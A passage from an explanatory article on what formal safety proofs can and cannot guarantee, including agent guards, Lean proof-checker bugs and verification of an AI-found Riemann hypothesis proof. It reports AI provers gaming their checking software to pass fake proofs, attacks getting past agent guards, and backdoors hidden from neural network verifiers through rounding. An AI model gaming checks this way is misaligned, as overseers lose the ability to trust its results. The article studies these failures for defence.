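A proof covers only what somebody has written down formally, and nobody has a complete formal definition of harm. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark represents each sentence as 30 numbers and draws a box around several rewordings of it. A tool can prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, but not that the box contains every way of asking the question.

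Guards for agents have the same limitation. In one test by Yu and colleagues, an attack changed a calendar because the formal rule was weaker than the sentence it came from. In a separate study, He and colleagues had to correct some of their rules and add missing ones while reviewing their results. The guard built by Sankar and colleagues checks an agent's actions but not what it writes to the user. In customer service and travel, attacks that do harm through that text still succeeded 30.2% of the time with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it.

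A proof also assumes, without checking, that its model of the system's environment is accurate. The drone benchmark uses a small neural network to approximate how a drone moves, so its proofs apply to that approximation. If a real drone behaves differently, for example in a strong wind, it might crash despite a correct proof. Proofs about software agents similarly assume that databases and tools report their state accurately.

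None of this work proves anything about a language model's behaviour in general. The competition's proofs cover particular regions of inputs, and a proof about a guard holds for any model, including one that constantly attempts forbidden actions. A general proof would need a precise statement of what good behaviour would be in every conversation and a method that could verify it for a network of that size, and nobody has either. Rice's theorem does not prevent a proof about one particular model.

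### How to diagnose a failed proof

The reactor engineers can investigate their failed proof in the following order, which puts the likeliest and most easily corrected causes first.

1. **Look for a counterexample.** They can simulate the controller or use a tool that checks every run up to a certain length. For a neural network, they can search for inputs that push the output towards the forbidden values. If they find a real violation, the claim is false as written, so they need to correct the controller or the claim. If the tool reports only a counterexample to induction, they should check whether the controller can reach that state.

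2. **Strengthen the invariant.** If the controller cannot reach the reported state, they should ask which fact excludes it and add that fact to the invariant, as with "y is not negative". They may have to repeat this many times or add several conditions together. If the language cannot express the condition they need, they should use a richer one.

3. **Refine the approximation.** If the tool works with bounds, the engineers can split the region of inputs, use tighter bounds or keep track of relationships between variables. They should also check whether the tool returned "unknown" because it does not support some operation in the system.

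4. **Add resources.** More time, more memory or a second tool may be enough once the invariant and the approximation are adequate. Dividing the system into parts and proving each one separately may help more than a faster computer.

5. **Only then suspect independence.** If the controller has finitely many states, or the claim concerns a ReLU network on a bounded region, independence from T is impossible, and the engineers should return to the earlier steps. For a program with unlimited data, they can look for a part whose safety depends on a difficult mathematical statement, as with the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. They can then try to prove the claim in a stronger system, but it will usually be easier to redesign that part of the controller so that its safety has a simple proof.

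## When should a successful safety proof be distrusted?

The reactor engineers should be suspicious of a safety proof that is found too easily. Every claim follows from contradictory assumptions, so a prover given such assumptions will succeed, often quickly. A proof may also be worthless because the proof checker has a bug or because the proved sentence is true for a reason unrelated to safety.

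### Contradictory and vacuous specifications

Suppose the engineers want to prove that a warehouse robot never hits anything. Different colleagues have contributed these assumptions:

1. The robot always moves at 1 metre per second or faster.
2. Whenever an obstacle is within 2 metres, the robot stands still.
3. At the start, a pillar stands 1 metre from the robot.

Assumptions 2 and 3 imply that the robot's speed at the start is 0, but assumption 1 implies that it is at least 1. The assumptions therefore prove both "the robot never hits anything" and "the robot hits something". If the engineers use a theorem prover to check only the first statement, it will report success.

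Without assumption 3, the other two assumptions are consistent and still prove that the robot never hits anything. They imply that no obstacle ever comes within 2 metres, because an obstacle that close would require the robot to move and stand still at once. The proof is valid, but verification engineers call it vacuous because it applies only to a warehouse where nothing ever comes within 2 metres of the robot.

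The simplest check is to run the prover on 0 = 1 with all the assumptions in place. If the assumptions are contradictory, it should find a proof in a few lines. If it finds none in an hour, they may still be contradictory.

A better check is to find a model, which here means one run of the robot that satisfies every assumption. Suppose the engineers weaken assumption 1 to "the robot moves whenever no obstacle is within 2 metres". A robot that stands beside the pillar forever then satisfies every assumption, so adding the assumptions to arithmetic introduces no contradiction. Gödel's second theorem does not prevent this check, because the engineers assume that arithmetic is consistent.

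The original assumptions 1 and 2 also pass that check, since a robot crossing an empty warehouse satisfies both. To detect the vacuity, the engineers can look for a run that satisfies both assumptions and in which an obstacle comes within 2 metres. No such run exists. They can also replace part of a claim with its opposite and see whether the proof still succeeds. Assumptions 1 and 2 prove both "whenever an obstacle is within 2 metres, the robot stands still" and "whenever an obstacle is within 2 metres, the robot speeds up", so neither sentence describes anything the robot will do.

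Formal statements of mathematical problems often contain such mistakes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the tools also certified the fault, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the theorem's assumptions could never all hold. These figures are not error rates, because some problems appear in several variants. In one problem, the Lean version expressed "N is the smallest period" as "no smaller number is a period", but Lean could easily prove that the smaller numbers were periods too. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, so a prover could solve the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

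A mistake that makes a claim false is easier to notice than one that makes it too weak or vacuous. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude 0. Setting *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 with exponent 3 then gives a counterexample, so no proof of it should pass the checker. A mistake that makes a claim too weak or vacuous makes the proof easier. *ProofGate*, an audit tool for AI-written Lean proofs, therefore includes a test that looks for counterexamples and tries to prove the theorem's negation.

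### Bugs in proof checkers

A proof checker can accept a false claim from good axioms if it has a bug. Designers limit this risk by making every proof pass through a small trusted core, called the kernel. If the kernel is correct, mistakes in the rest of the software can't let a false theorem through.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that we eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if we keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false". In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that when Lean's kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped parameters that the type's contents never mentioned, without checking them. Kumar's proof contained an ill-formed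 expression in one of these unchecked parameters.

The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records its release on 28 July. De Moura, who created Lean, stresses that the fault was in the program and not in Lean's theory. The engineers would see a proof of "false" in either case, but a corrected checker would reject that proof if the fault was in the program, whereas every correct checker would accept it if the theory itself was contradictory.

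Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean. Nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but accepted it because of a different bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) argued that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. He said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel missed, and compared using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Selsam was looking for bugs, so this doesn't show that independent checkers have caught errors in ordinary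 use, but it does show that Lean's kernel and nanoda usually fail in different places.

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the 10 August release, lists five definite soundness bugs, including Kumar's. Two of them could let a false proof pass comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. The other three did not affect comparator. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one of these three with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel.

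Some false proofs don't involve a kernel bug. In September, Ilunga (2026) showed Lean apparently accepting a tiny proof of Fermat's theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The proof exploited a fault in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a test release of 4.34.0. Anyone who asks Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem can see that something is wrong.

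Other proof assistants have similar histories. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq (now called Rocq).

### Rounding errors in neural network verifiers

Neural network verifiers can also be wrong because they usually reason about exact numbers, while computers round. In the standard 64-bit format, the numbers that can be represented just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. A computer that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶ gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding 1, it gets 1. If a safety claim requires outputs of at most 0.5, a verifier that calculates in the first order can certify a network that violates the claim on hardware that uses the second.

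In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues used this kind of error to fool MIPVerify, a verifier that in theory settles every case. They built networks with weights of very different sizes, so that rounding hid part of the network from the verifier, and put a backdoor in that part. Slightly perturbing the weights defeated their attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

A more careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its range always contains the exact answer. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed in 2025 that this is not enough, because the deployed network does not compute the exact answer. They built networks whose behavior depends on the order or precision of the calculations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for them. To rule out such errors, the engineers would have to verify the rounded calculations that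 the reactor's hardware will perform, which is much harder.

None of this makes the axioms of arithmetic contradictory. The verifier proves a claim about one calculation, and the controller carries out another.

### AI provers that exploit the checking software

Developers often train AI provers by rewarding them whenever the checking software accepts a proof. If the software has a loophole, this training can reward the prover for using it.

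In May 2025, a Lean user traced three wrong solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in Lean, according to a post in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025). The proofs used a command that searches Lean's library for helpful facts. This command sometimes suppressed all warnings and errors, so Lean seemed to accept a theorem without adding it to the list of proved results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count one affected solution on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and two on PutnamBench, a harder one. The developers fixed the bug in Lean 4.20.0. In the same archive, Jason Rute expected DeepSeek's miniF2F score to change by only one solution, but urged the company to recheck everything. Checking whether Lean's list contained the finished theorem would have exposed all three proofs.

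*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports a larger case. About 80 steps into training, the prover's success rate jumped. The developers found that their software checked whether Lean accepted the file and whether the theorem's statement was unchanged, but let the prover edit everything around the statement. The prover had learned to insert commands and definitions that made fake proofs pass. The developers added a program that inspects the structure of each file for such tricks, then resumed training from step 80. The table compares the two versions on 1,024 training problems.

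| Share of proofs that pass | Prover that learned to cheat | Prover trained after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The theorem's statement is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The file also contains no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The prover that appeared to score worse was therefore much better at real proofs. The loophole was in the evaluation software, and Lean's kernel worked correctly.

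The forum post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* predicts that AI systems trained to get past formal checks will learn to attack the checks themselves. Lean developer Joachim Breitner is more sceptical, writing in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody asked it to. The DeepSeek case shows that a prover can end up relying on a Lean bug without being asked, whether or not it was trying to. So far the documented cases involve the software around the kernel, but the engineers should assume that a prover trained against any one checker may find that checker's faults.

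### Checkers that come with a proof

A proof checker is a program, so one can try to prove it correct. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, so any such attempt must either add an assumption or settle for a weaker result.

HOL Light has a kernel of only about 400 lines. In 2006 its author, John Harrison, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that kernel, leaving out the rules for new definitions. He first proved the logic consistent without its axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the full logic consistent, he added an axiom to the HOL Light system doing the proof, stating that a much larger infinite set exists.

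MetaRocq is a checker for most of Rocq's theory, written and verified in Rocq. Sozeau and colleagues proved that it follows Rocq's rules, but they assumed that simplifying a well-formed expression always ends. That assumption implies that the theory is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove the assumption if the theory is consistent.

For Lean, the natural extra assumption concerns set theory. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC. Earlier work showed that Lean's theory is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that the two theories also prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, including all safety properties.

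Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean project aims to verify a Lean checker and the theory behind it. At the time of the Collatz episode, its consistency proof did not yet cover the data types involved, and its checker contained a bug copied from the official kernel. De Moura notes that finishing the proof would have revealed the mistake. In December 2026 Breitner mentioned rumours of an unpublished, AI-written proof that completed the theoretical part.

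Breitner meanwhile supervised Claude in writing and verifying another checker, con-leche. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A proof of "false" has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one if the result holds. A compiler bug could still make the running program behave differently from the verified code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

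| Checker | What its developers have proved | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | A model of its core proves no contradiction | A very large infinite set exists |
| MetaRocq | It follows Rocq's rules | Simplifying an expression always ends |
| Lean4Lean | Parts of the checker and theory are correct | A full consistency proof needs axioms beyond Lean's |
| con-leche | Whatever it accepts has a model in set theory | That set theory is consistent |

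The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the proof gives no new reason for trust to somebody who doubts Lean's theory. It is valuable to people who accept the set theory and mainly fear programming mistakes. Kumar's was a real example of such a mistake.

### How the Lean community checked the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read it all, so the community had to establish its correctness another way. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on the Xena blog a week earlier.

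1. **Is the formal statement right?** Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted it. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** The community wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
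4. **Is the proof valid?** The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it.

The checkers worked on an exported file that contained only the proof, so no malicious program in the source code could interfere with them. Some of the summer's bugs had depended on that kind of interference.

Sutherland (2026) lists further precautions in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition. The theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

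Lean4Lean reached its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one of its data types, while a newer con-leche accepted it. These failures were not evidence against the proof, just as a verifier's "unknown" is not evidence that a reactor is unsafe.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on other computers with the same result, and later confirmed a shortened, 76,000-line version of the proof. The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so a valid proof guarantees that it is true if Lean's theory is consistent, as with a safety property.

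The engineers could copy almost all of this procedure for a huge AI-written safety proof, but the first question would be the hard one. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement that mathematicians have understood for over a century, whereas a claim about a reactor needs definitions of the valves, the sensors and the forbidden states. Formal mathematics has this problem too. Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, a gap that rerunning a checker cannot reveal.

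### The car that proves the wrong thing

A proof can pass every one of these tests and still lead to a bad decision. The researcher Alex Flint gives the example of an autonomous car that can take a fast route, arriving at 1 pm, or a slow one, arriving at 2 pm. The car knows the road network and its own program. It goes through a shuffled list of sentences of this form:

> If I take the fast route, I arrive at such a time, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at such a time.

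For each sentence, the car searches for a proof of up to a million characters. When it finds one, it stops and takes whichever route has the earlier time in that sentence. Suppose the first sentence, F, happens to be "if I take the fast route, I arrive at 3 pm, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at 2 pm". The car can reason as follows:

1. Suppose F has a proof within the limit. Then the car will find it and take the slow route, because 2 pm is earlier than 3 pm.
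2. It will then arrive at 2 pm, so the second half of F is true.
3. It will not take the fast route, so the first half of F is true as well. In logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false.
4. So if F has a proof, F is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, F has a proof.

The car finds the proof, takes the slow route and arrives an hour late. One reader objected that Löb's theorem assumes proofs of unlimited length. Critch's version covers searches that limit proof length, so the argument still works if the limit is high enough to allow the proof.

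F is true, even though the fast route would get the car there at 1 pm. The car takes the slow route and arrives at 2 pm, and because it never takes the fast route, nothing contradicts the first half of F. The car can also prove from its map that if it takes the fast route, it arrives at 1 pm. Together, the two sentences about the fast route imply only that the car does not take it, which is correct. The car's axioms can be consistent and even sound, and the proof checker has made no mistake.

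The fault is in the rule for choosing a route. The rule uses "if I take the fast route, I arrive at 3 pm" as a forecast of what would happen on that route, but the sentence is true only because the car doesn't take it. The sentence is vacuously true, as in the warehouse robot example, except that here the proof itself causes the condition to fail. If the sentence with the correct times had come first, the same reasoning would have sent the car down the fast route, so the car's choice depends on the order produced by the shuffle.

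Flint's remedy is to estimate each route's arrival time directly from distance and traffic. The reactor engineers should be equally wary of a proof that "if the controller opens the relief valve, the pressure stays safe". It may be valid only because the controller never opens the valve.
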